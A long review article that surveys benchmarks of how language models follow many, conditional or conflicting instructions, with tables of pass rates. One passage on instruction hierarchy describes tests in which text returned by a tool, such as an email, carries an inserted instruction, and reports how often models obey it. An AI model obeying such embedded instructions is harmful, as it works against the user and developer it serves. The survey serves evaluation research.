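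| Constraints | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

The largest falls partly reflect the number of constraints, which rises from one in the first reply to three in the last. But accuracy remained lower even after both kinds of conversation had three constraints, so adding them one at a time seems to have done some harm too.

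SEQUOR's longer conversations do not fully explain why its results differ from ComplexIF's. In some of them, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten messages. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, even late in the conversation, then began to fall again within a few replies.

ComplexIF could miss such a decline for several reasons. Its shortest conversations have four messages, so it cannot detect a drop immediately after the first reply. The earlier replies given to the tested model also come from a strong model. In one published example those replies follow the rules, which gives the tested model a pattern to copy. In SEQUOR, the earlier replies are the tested model's own, including any that broke a rule. Xu and colleagues also discarded tasks that the strong model could not solve, which may have removed conversations in which even that model stopped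 following a constraint.

In a separate check of SEQUOR's scoring, Canaverde and colleagues found that the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant answers. If these errors are independent, perfect replies under three constraints would pass only about 69% of the time. A constant error rate would lower scores throughout a conversation without making them decline. However, the check used single answers outside any conversation, and Kutomanov points out that the data cannot show whether the judge's errors grow as conversations get longer.

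### Judged constraints and smaller models

LIFT (October 2026), the document-drafting benchmark from Goldstein and colleagues, combines constraints that a program can check, such as writing a section in German or using "tournament" three times, with constraints that need a model judge, such as explaining the significance of an ice hockey championship.

GPT-5.5's score fell little as the number of judged or program-checked constraints increased. On short documents with an outline, it fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Adding judged constraints reduced GPT-5 nano's score more than adding program-checked ones, possibly because most judged constraints require particular content, while many program-checked ones concern only the form of the text.

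The judge was lenient. Human annotators labelled 305 pairs of constraints and responses, and found that 78 of the responses broke their constraint. The judge accepted 45 of those 78, and rejected only six of the 227 that the annotators had accepted. Scores on judged constraints are therefore probably too high, and small differences between models mean little. But leniency does not explain GPT-5 nano's decline, because accepting bad answers would tend to hide failures.

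Model judges can also be too lenient about rules that a program could check. In a comparison by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov cites, a program passed 21.3% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a model judge passed 65.7%. A study that relies on a model judge could therefore miss most of a steep fall in the all-pass rate.

Models did much better on ComplexIF's second set of tasks, where judges mark most of the requirements, than on its program-checked constraints. They satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements, such as keeping to a persona. Tasks had about seven requirements on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied all of them on only 76.5% of tasks. Xu and colleagues scored the same answers with three judges, and a model's score varied by about 7 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient. The ranking of models hardly changed, so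 such scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an answer is correct.

LIFT tests some of the most recent models in this area of research, and the newer ones do not always score higher. The table compares average scores on documents with an outline and on documents without one, in which every constraint applies to the whole text.

| Model | With an outline | Without an outline |
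|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The gap between the two columns remained for almost every model when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. But they did not check each task for contradictory constraints. Contradictions are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text, so some of the gap may come from requests that no answer could fully satisfy.

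### Measuring instruction capacity

Kutomanov argues that none of these benchmarks can determine the maximum number of instructions a model can follow, because their instructions differ in difficulty and share one text. Instruction Capacity (October 2026) proposes a method that avoids both problems by using independent word replacements in a meaningless text.

Every word that needs replacing is a separate pass-or-fail trial, with a known position in the text and rule number. A statistical model then estimates how the chance of success depends on the length of the text, the position of the word, the density of replacements, the number of rules and the rule's place in the list. The instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the expected success rate equals a chosen level, such as 95%.

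So far Kutomanov has applied the method only to GPT-4o mini, whose capacity at 95% was about 37 or 38 rules. This is weak evidence about current models. In IFScale, where the instructions had to fit into a coherent report, the same model fell below 95% with far fewer instructions, including 94% of ten required words and only 66% of fifty. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to express the load of any prompt in common units, but the difference between the two tasks suggests that a capacity measured on one kind of instruction may not carry over to another.

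### Which constraints fail first

Models can become unreliable at meeting a constraint in a long list, even if it is easy alone. Vasileva measured how often 15 models met each type of constraint, both alone and on average across lists of one to twelve constraints. The models met all seven types in this table nearly every time when each was given alone.

| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Average pass rate over all lists |
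|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Overall, pass rates for lexical constraints, which concern vocabulary, declined only about half as fast as those for structural constraints, but the decline varied widely by constraint. Pass rates for required and forbidden words fell little, while the pass rate for acrostics fell below half its starting level with six constraints. An acrostic depends on the number and order of sentences as well as on word choice.

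Vasileva instead proposes dividing constraints into those that need a single decision, such as including a word, and those that need the model to keep track of something throughout the answer. To separate them, Vasileva subtracted the pass rate from a score that gives partial credit for coming close. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model understood the constraint but could not maintain it. Compliance did tend to decline faster for constraints with larger gaps, with a correlation of −0.58 between gap and slope.

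There are substantial exceptions, such as the ban on a given letter, which has one of the largest gaps, at 49 percentage points, yet kept 95% of its initial pass rate at eight or more constraints. A ban on repeating any pair of words has a gap of 40 points and kept 86%. Vasileva found that most violations of the letter ban came in the first fifth of the answer, and concluded that models either use the letter almost immediately or avoid it throughout. This does not fit the idea that models gradually lose track of the instruction.

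Another possible cause of the gap is simpler. A rule that applies to every word or sentence gives an answer many chances to fail, so an answer can comply almost everywhere, earn nearly all the partial credit and still break the rule. Such a rule is also more sensitive to a small load effect. Suppose a rule applies to 50 words and the model gets each one right independently 99% of the time. The whole answer then passes about 61% of the time, but only about 36% if the rate per word drops to 98%. For a rule that needs a single correct decision, the same drop lowers the pass rate only from 99% to 98%.

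In an example from Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov discusses, no line of a program could exceed 79 characters. When this was the only style rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. When five other style rules were added, the rates fell to 2% and 20%. A single long line breaks the rule, and the other rules may have made lines longer. As Kutomanov notes, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from the models' limits and how much from the rules being harder to satisfy together.

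In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and twenty instructions and checked compliance with a program. With one instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5 mini 20%. Compliance fell least for lexical instructions, as in Vasileva's results, and most for format and length instructions.

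Part of this fall was unavoidable, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random without removing contradictions. One instruction requires the whole answer to be valid JSON, a strict data format, and is incompatible with nine others, such as those that require headings. The pool has only 22 instructions, so a list of twenty that includes the JSON rule also includes at least seven of the nine. A model that obeys the JSON rule can follow at most 13 of the twenty instructions, or 65%. This may explain why format falls so far here, while bullet lists and tables held up relatively well in Vasileva's test, which removed impossible combinations.

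Anand and Chattaraj's tests of pairs are closer to a test for interaction. They classed about 12% of the 216 pairs that an answer could satisfy as failing as a pair significantly more often than the separate pass rates predicted. For example, no answer contained both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". The 12% figure is uncertain, since it lies just outside its published confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. But Vasileva's φ coefficients could have missed such clashes, because they measure only whether failures coincide.

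Other rankings measure difficulty instead of decline. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found that models met 53% of format constraints, 33% of word constraints (such as starting each sentence with the last word of the one before) and only about 20% of sentence constraints. In LIFT, leading models nearly always followed the outline, kept to the required number of emoji and covered the required content, but their results differed on lists, tables, code and letter case. Each study groups its constraints differently, so categories with the same name are not directly comparable.

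### Order and position

With up to twelve constraints, the order of the list hardly matters. Vasileva shuffled every list and found an average absolute correlation of only 0.03 between a constraint's position and its pass rate.

To measure the effect of a word's position in IFScale's lists, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means models missed later words more often. The paper reports that the ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words and fell back towards 1 on the longest lists. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, had a ratio of 2.9 at 250 words and 1.6 at 500.

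Their results include exceptions to this pattern, which they call universal. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 0.49 at 250 words, so it missed earlier words about twice as often as later ones. Some of the high ratios also come from very few errors. The ratio of 2.3 for o3 at 250 words is based on about 27 missing words across five reports.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the ratio's return towards 1 as a shift from favouring early instructions to failing uniformly. For weak models, much of this change follows mathematically from their high error rates. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of words on the longest lists. Even if it had missed every word in the last two thirds, its error rate in the first third would have been about 80%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.25.

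Older experiments found that the direction of the effect depends on the model. Kutomanov describes a study in which Li and colleagues asked models to include 3 to 20 given words and shuffled the order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included early words more often, while the smaller Llama 2 and Llama 3 models included later ones more often. Zeng and colleagues found that several models did better when the hardest constraints came first. Putting the most important instructions first is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

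Compliance can also depend on where in the answer a requirement applies. Kutomanov cites work by Mittal, who combined format rules with a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Overall compliance fell by 2% to 21%, but compliance with requirements for the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. In LongGenBench, which requires particular facts at particular places in a very long text, compliance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens.

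### Proposed explanations

Researchers have measured these patterns far more thoroughly than they have tested explanations for them. One explanation with experimental support is that models lack room to reason, since DeepSeek V4 Pro handled more constraints when Vasileva raised its output limit. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 included thousands of required words in a single report but often failed when given seven constraints.

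In conversations, models may also have trouble finding instructions from earlier messages. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark with up to 20 user messages and six requirements checked by a program. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by an average of 22 percentage points. Models therefore missed some requirements because they failed to use earlier text, not because they were unable to meet them. Repetition would help less with a short list in a single message, where every instruction is already close to the answer.

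Interference between remembered items is another possibility. In an experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of updates to several labelled values and then had to give the latest value for each label. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46, even though the input length stayed the same. But this task tests recall from the input, and a model can recall every instruction and still fail to write a text that satisfies all of them.

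Several authors attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights parts of the preceding text as it produces each token. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that the position effects in IFScale reflect a limit of the models' architecture, but they examined only the models' finished reports. Vasileva similarly describes a finite resource that additional constraints use up, but does not measure such a resource inside a model.

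Other researchers have looked at attention. Kutomanov reports that Zeng and colleagues linked the advantage of putting hard constraints first to how a model distributes attention among the constraints. Gong and Zhang trained small models to decide whether each item in a sequence matched the one a fixed number of steps earlier. As that number grew, the models' attention became more spread out, which Gong and Zhang connected to the models' limited capacity. Both findings are associations, and Gong and Zhang's small models did not follow written instructions. To show that attention causes the failures, researchers would need to increase a current model's attention to an instruction it had neglected and check whether it then followed that instruction without dropping others.

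## Rules that modify or contradict one another

Most of the constraints in these tests apply to every answer. But in price lists, contracts and tax codes, some rules apply only under certain conditions, and others change or cancel those rules. A model has to work out which rules are in force before it can follow them. Sometimes two rules conflict and nothing establishes which takes priority, so no answer can satisfy both.

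### A baggage fee with an exception to its exemption

Suppose an airline charges for a checked bag as follows.

1. A checked bag costs $40.
2. Members of the airline's loyalty scheme do not pay this fee.
3. Members travelling on a basic fare do pay it.
4. A bag over 23 kg costs an extra $100, and a bag over 158 cm (length, width and height added together) costs an extra $150. If a bag exceeds both limits, only the higher charge applies.
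5. The total is the bag fee plus any extra charge.

Maya is a member on a standard fare and has a 26 kg bag within the size limit. Rule 2 removes the $40 fee and rule 4 adds $100, so she pays $100. If she were on a basic fare, rule 3 would restore the $40 fee and she would pay $140. The type of fare makes no difference for non-members.

Rules 2, 3 and 4 are conditional. Rule 3 is also *nested* in rule 2, since it matters only to passengers who would otherwise be exempt, and it *overrides* their exemption. Rule 5 is *chained* to the others because it uses their results, so a mistake about the exemption carries through to the total.

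The price depends on four yes-or-no conditions: whether the passenger is a member, whether the fare is basic, whether the bag is too heavy, and whether it is too large.

| Passenger | Bag within both limits | Too heavy | Too large | Too heavy and too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, standard fare | $40 | $140 | $190 | $190 |
| Non-member, basic fare | $40 | $140 | $190 | $190 |
| Member, standard fare | $0 | $100 | $150 | $150 |
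| Member, basic fare | $40 | $140 | $190 | $190 |

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible cases, so *n* conditions give up to 2ⁿ. Four conditions give up to 16 cases, ten give up to 1,024, and twenty give up to about a million. The actual number may be lower because some combinations may never occur. Different cases can also have the same answer. In this example, 16 cases lead to only six prices. Cases multiply in the same way when the dose of a medicine depends on a patient's age, kidney function and other drugs.

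Testing one condition at a time can miss the interactions. A tester might start with a non-member on a standard fare with an ordinary bag, then change each of the four conditions separately, which makes five cases. A model that ignored rule 3 and always added both extra charges would price all five correctly but get seven of the 16 cases wrong.

### Branches, chains and nesting

ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark by Wen and colleagues, uses four ways of composing constraints. An instruction can contain a *single* constraint, or several joined by *and*, which all apply at once. In a *chain*, the model has to complete several tasks in order. In a *selection*, a condition decides which branch the model should follow. Any of these can contain another, such as a selection inside a branch of another selection.

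The benchmark has 1,150 instructions, and Wen and colleagues wrote 5,306 yes-or-no questions to score the answers. They used programs to check countable features and GPT-4 to judge the rest. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did best of the 15 models they tested. It met 88% of requirements joined by *and*, 77% of those in chains and 77% of those in selections. When an instruction combined chains with selections, it met 68%. These scores are out of date, since every model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier.

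Part of this decline comes from the scoring. If a model chose the wrong branch or failed an early task in a chain, every question that depended on that step also counted as failed. This is reasonable, since a perfect answer to the wrong branch is useless. But a single error lowers the score more in a chain or selection than in a list joined by *and*, so the lower scores do not show that the later requirements were harder to carry out.

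In a stricter test, Wen and colleagues changed one fact in an instruction and kept the rest the same. For example, they replaced the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse, so that a rule about animals now applied. A model passed only if it answered every version of the instruction correctly. On instructions with nested selections, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of these groups of versions. The test prevents a model from succeeding by always favouring one branch. This was a real risk in the two-branch instructions, where annotators had at first made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, and Wen and colleagues had to add versions to even this out.

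Wen and colleagues tried splitting instructions into steps on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it did not help. The model met 68% of requirements when it received the whole instruction and 65% when it received the steps in separate messages, with the choice of branch as a separate step. They suspect that errors accumulated from one message to the next.

More recent models can still be sensitive to the order in which an instruction presents a choice. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models that take video as input. Some of its instructions have two branches, such as one set of requirements if a plant in the video is reviving and another if it is wilting. For 26 of these, the researchers swapped the branches and checked whether the model still chose the right one. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in both orders in 21 cases and GPT-5.4 in 17. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, chose correctly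 in at least one order in 11 cases but in both in only four. A model may choose the wrong branch because it misjudges the video, but the video is the same in both orders, so most of the inconsistency probably comes from the order.

### Long instructions for agents

Instructions for agents that use tools such as search functions and databases often contain many conditional rules. AGENTIF, the 2025 benchmark built from real applications, has 707 instructions averaging about 2,400 tokens. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them, and models did worst on constraints with a complex structure and on rules in tool descriptions. But each instruction contains many constraints, so much of this low rate could come from the accumulated chance of breaking at least one.

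In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks that required tools, with about seven types of constraint per task. Some constraints were conditional rules about the order of actions, such as obtaining authorisation before reading certain data, or writing a log entry at the same time as updating a record. Others limited the number of tool calls or fixed the format of the final answer. A program checked every step, rejected calls that broke a rule and explained the violation so the model could try to correct itself.

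| Model, with reasoning turned on | Solved without any violation | Solved, including after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 recovered better after breaking one. The difference matters because a real system may not be able to undo an unauthorised action.

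CCTU is weaker evidence about conditional rules in particular. The models most often broke requirements for the content of the final answer and limits on the number of tool calls, and the ordering rules appeared in fewer tasks. The underlying tasks are also hard, and the main results include no run without the added constraints, so it is unclear how many failures the constraints caused. All four models in the table now have newer successors.

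### Choosing a rule and carrying it out

A model can fail by choosing the wrong rules or by misapplying the right ones. If Maya travels on a basic fare and the model charges $100, it has missed rule 3. If it applies rule 3 but adds $40 and $100 to get $130, it has made an arithmetic mistake. A calculator would prevent only the second error, so the two need different remedies.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) measured them separately in *RuleArena*. They collected 95 real rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, US income tax law and the agreements that govern NBA player transactions. From these they made 816 problems at three levels of difficulty. For each answer, they estimated what share of the relevant rules the model had applied and, in the airline and tax problems, what share of the applied rules it had worked out correctly. GPT-4o extracted the steps from the answers, so the figures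 are approximate. The table shows GPT-4o's own results on some of the problems.

| Problems | Relevant rules applied | Applied rules worked out correctly | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest airline problems | 61.6% | 86.2% | 2% |
| The same, after one solved example | 88.5% | 92.2% | 32% |
| Easiest tax problems | 100% | 96.5% | 42% |
| Hardest tax problems, after one solved example | 89.3% | 98.2% | 0% |

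GPT-4o's main source of error differed between domains. On the easiest airline problems, it left out more than a third of the relevant rules. On the easiest tax problems, it applied essentially all the relevant rules, so its wrong answers came from mistakes in working them out. On the hardest tax problems, it applied most of the rules and worked out nearly all of those correctly, but it got no final answers right because a single mistake anywhere makes the total wrong.

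Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in some cases. One was American Airlines' version of rule 4 in the worked example, under which a bag that is both overweight and oversize incurs only the higher fee. For a bag with an overweight fee of $200 and an oversize fee of $30, a model added the two and charged $230. In the NBA problems, models also confused similar rules, for example by giving a team below the salary cap an exception meant for teams above it. Models misapplied rules most often when a rule combined two or more earlier results.

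These results also come from older models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 46% of the hardest airline problems after seeing one example, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Current models could score much higher still.

### Rules for parts of an answer

Some rules apply only to one part of an answer, so the model has to create that part and put the right content in it. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a financial report whose executive summary must contain a "Highlights" section made up of a single sentence that includes "YoY" (year on year). A search of the whole report would accept "YoY" in the wrong place. The paper's program first finds the section and then checks the text inside it.

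Mao and Chen examined 606 prompts with format requirements, taken from software projects on GitHub, and found that 68% had at least one requirement nested inside another. Their benchmark has 150 prompts at each of four nesting depths. At depth 0, the constraints apply to the whole answer, while at depth 3 they can apply to a part within a part within a part. Of the seven models Mao and Chen tested, GPT-5.5 did best.

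| Model and rate | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all-pass rate | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, per-constraint pass rate | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all-pass rate | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all-pass rate | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, per-constraint pass rate | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% |

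Mao and Chen attribute the decline to depth, but the number of constraints appears to rise with depth. Their sample prompt at depth 0 has one constraint, that the answer be in lower case, while the one at depth 3 has at least six. GPT-5.5's per-constraint pass rate was no lower at depth 3 than at depth 1, so the fall in its all-pass rate between those depths could come from the additional constraints.

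The drop from depth 0 to depth 1 is too large to explain this way, because the per-constraint rate fell as well. Much of the drop seems to come from answers in which the program could not find the required part, so every constraint inside that part failed too. Gemini 3 Flash met each of the five hardest types of constraint, such as an exact number of characters, at least 78% of the time, yet its overall per-constraint rate was only 24%. Both figures can be correct only if the rates for each type exclude parts the program could not find. Gemini therefore usually met a requirement when the surrounding structure was present, but often failed to produce that structure.

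### Requests that no answer can satisfy

In the baggage rules, rule 3 resolves the conflict between the fee and the exemption. When nothing resolves a conflict, a useful response would point out the conflict and ask which rule matters more.

VCIFBench, by Xu and colleagues, includes a separate set of 100 instructions, Conflict-100, in which two or three constraints cannot all be met, though removing any one of them makes the rest possible. For example, one instruction about a cooking video requires the answer to mention visible ingredients but also requires every significant noun phrase to refer to a person or a utensil. The instructions contain no hint that a conflict might exist.

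Ten models gave 1,000 responses to 100 instructions with incompatible requirements. Only 60 responses mentioned the incompatibility, and 54 identified the whole conflict. For 65 of the instructions, no response mentioned a conflict. Seven of the models were fairly small open ones, which may have lowered the average. But even if all 60 responses came from the three Google and OpenAI models, those models would have mentioned a conflict in only a fifth of their responses.

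Xu and colleagues then examined 152 responses that were well written and accurate about the video. About 94% proceeded without recognising the conflict, and most of the 152 met a convenient subset of the constraints and broke the rest. Twenty-five responses showed a clear preference between a requirement and a prohibition, and 23 of them followed the requirement.

Vasileva's 444 impossible prompts show which constraints models violate. Some prompts contain a direct contradiction, such as requiring a word but banning one of its letters. Others conflict in their details, such as requiring a three-sentence text whose sentences' first letters spell a five-letter word. The scoring program passed no answer from any of the 15 models, as it should when no answer can meet every constraint.

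The table shows how often models met each of two conflicting constraints, and how often they met each one when it was the only constraint in the prompt.

| Constraint met more often | In conflict | Alone | Constraint met less often | In conflict | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a given letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a given total | 0% | 49% |
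| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% | 87% | Change sentence length in one direction only | 7% | 52% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | 86% | Repeat no word | 2% | 47% |
| Put a set of animals in the right order | 33% | 65% | Avoid the letter "r", which every animal's name contains | 7% | 47% |

Vasileva explains these results by saying that models favour concrete requirements over abstract bans, prohibitions over requirements, and natural prose over an imposed structure. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep the constraint they have put more planning into. The first two preferences conflict, since models follow the requirement over the ban in the first row and the ban over the requirement in the second.

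In every row, the constraint that models met more often was also the easier one to meet alone. A model that tried to follow both constraints without detecting the contradiction would usually meet the easier one and therefore fail the other. This simpler explanation fits the pattern, so the results do not show that models deliberately choose which constraint to sacrifice. The last two rows are also based on only three prompts each.

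The same explanation applies to the 389 impossible prompts in which many constraints clashed instead of two. On these prompts, models usually avoided a forbidden word but almost never met exact counts, which are hard even in a short list. Adding two, four or six compatible constraints to a contradiction made little difference. Models still included the required words in 82% to 89% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 4%.

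### Why impossible requests need a separate score

A model that breaks a constraint in an impossible request has not become less reliable, because no model could have done better. Including such requests in a test of longer and longer lists can create a decline that has nothing to do with the model. If a share *u* of the requests is impossible, then:

measured all-pass rate = (1 − *u*) × all-pass rate on the possible requests

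The share *u* tends to rise with the number of constraints because a longer list has more pairs that can clash. If all the combinations that Vasileva's software rejected were impossible and had stayed in the test, a perfect model's all-pass rate would have been 68% with four constraints, 18% with eight and 2% with twelve.

A single contradiction lowers the per-constraint pass rate most on short lists. If one pair in a list of *k* constraints is contradictory, the best possible rate is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 50% for a list of two and 92% for a list of twelve. This rise in the maximum could hide a real decline in reliability as lists grow.

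Xu and colleagues, like Vasileva, keep their deliberately impossible requests out of their main results. Accidental contradictions are harder to exclude. Even after automated checks of the ordinary VCIFBench instructions, Xu and colleagues found some by hand, such as a required phrase that was incompatible with the required language of the answer.

### Instructions of different authority

Some conflicts have a right answer because the instructions come from sources with different authority. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, usually ranks above the user's messages. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, ranks last. In a simple case from *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), the system prompt requires answers in JSON and the user asks for plain text, so the model should answer in JSON.

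*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions with different levels of authority, five times each. In one type, the user challenges the system prompt, sometimes indirectly, as when the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". In the other type, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and the text returned by a tool contains another instruction. Programs and model judges decided whether the model followed the instruction with more authority.

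Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across models. On average, models complied in 84.6% of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool. Models that did well on one type of conflict did not always do well on the other.

These pass rates are meaningful because a correct response exists in every case. McCauley and colleagues also ran 365 scenarios without a conflict and reported them separately, which helps distinguish a model that obeys the wrong instruction from one that cannot do the task.

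The rates are far higher than the 6% of responses that noticed a conflict in Conflict-100, but the tests require different things. When one instruction has more authority, a model can usually pass by following it, without mentioning the conflict. In Conflict-100 all the constraints come from the same user, so the model has to discover the contradiction on its own. In some of the tool conflicts, the model could follow both instructions. For example, it could summarise the emails and also obey an instruction hidden in one of them, but it would then fail the test, because a tool's output has no authority to give instructions.

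Compliance also depended on the rule. In conflicts with the user, models were worst at respecting limits on which tools they could call. In conflicts with a tool, they were better at refusing unauthorised actions and disclosures than at keeping the inserted text from changing the answer's language or facts. Stronger warnings in the system prompt helped some models but not others.

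## New combinations of familiar parts

Each rule in a request may appear many times in a model's training data without the rules ever appearing together. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that the model learned separately. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice", because "twice" works the same way with every verb. A model may instead have learned what "twice" does only to the verbs that appeared with it in training. It would then succeed on "dax" alone and on "walk twice" but fail on "dax twice".

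### One verb held back

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test of this ability called SCAN. The model translates a command into a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words combine into 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent neural networks, an older design than current language models use, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

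In the best-known experiment, the training set contained "jump" only as a command by itself, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The networks then had to translate commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of them right. When Lake and Baroni instead divided the commands at random, so that every word appeared in many training combinations, the best network got 99.8% of the new commands right.

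The same experiment with "turn left" held back gave 90.3% accuracy. The networks did better because the action LTURN also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so they had training examples of its use in combinations, whereas JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump". A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would have needed no combined "jump" commands in the training set, but the networks improved gradually as these were added, reaching 38% accuracy on the remaining ones with eight examples and 88% with 32.

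In another split, the networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and 60.2% when it was forced to produce the correct number of actions. But the longer commands also combined phrases that were never combined in training, so this split doesn't test length alone.

### CFQ and COGS

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how new a set of combinations is. Their dataset, CFQ, has about 239,000 English questions for a model to translate into database queries. They split the questions into training and test sets so that the individual parts were about equally common in both, while the combinations differed as much as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?"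 and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

Three kinds of neural network scored above 97% when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, and below 20% when the combinations in the test set were as new as possible. Across many splits, the novelty of the combinations accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in these networks' accuracy, and differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%.

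COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests how well models translate English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog", for example, appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in testing ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Networks scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentences and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. They did worse on new sentence structures than on familiar words in new positions.

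Some of this difficulty came from notation rather than meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas' notation greatly affected scores on COGS. A model can therefore interpret a new sentence correctly and still fail because the required notation is awkward.

### What large models did to these tests

By 2022, large pretrained models could nearly solve all three tests with the right prompts. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) split each SCAN command into shorter ones. To translate "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", and so on, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Given eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, the model reached 99.7% accuracy.

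*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to more natural sentences. The model first parsed a sentence's grammar, and a program used the parse to select examples that covered as many parts of the sentence as possible. The model then translated increasingly complex pieces of the sentence in turn. The extended method scored 95% on CFQ and 99.2% on COGS.

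These results show that a large model can handle new combinations, but the experiments tested a different ability from the original ones. The researchers taught the model how to split a problem, while the earlier networks had to learn the structure without that help. The model had also seen "jump" in many combinations during pretraining, so "jump twice" was not new to it in the way it was to the earlier networks. In SCAN, the model could write short Python expressions that a script expanded into full action sequences, so long outputs were much less of a difficulty.

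Changes in training help too. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce reference answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its results. Fu and Liu (2026) compared the two in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* and found that reinforcement learning did better on several tests of new combinations. The supervised models relied too much on combinations common in the training data.

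### The compositionality gap

The capital of Hamlet's country is Copenhagen. To answer that question a model needs two facts: Hamlet's country is Denmark, and the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both steps correctly when asked separately:

compositionality gap = (questions with both steps right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with both steps right)

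Suppose a model receives 100 two-step questions. It gets both steps right for 80 of them when the steps are asked separately, and answers 48 of those 80 correctly when the steps are combined. The gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%. The other 20 questions do not count, because a missing fact could explain any failure on them.

In 2023, Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40% that did not shrink with model size, according to Vasileva. The models they compared were versions of GPT-3. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports similar results for three small open models on 20 questions:

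| Model | First step right | Second step right | Combined question right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 37% or 42% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 45% |

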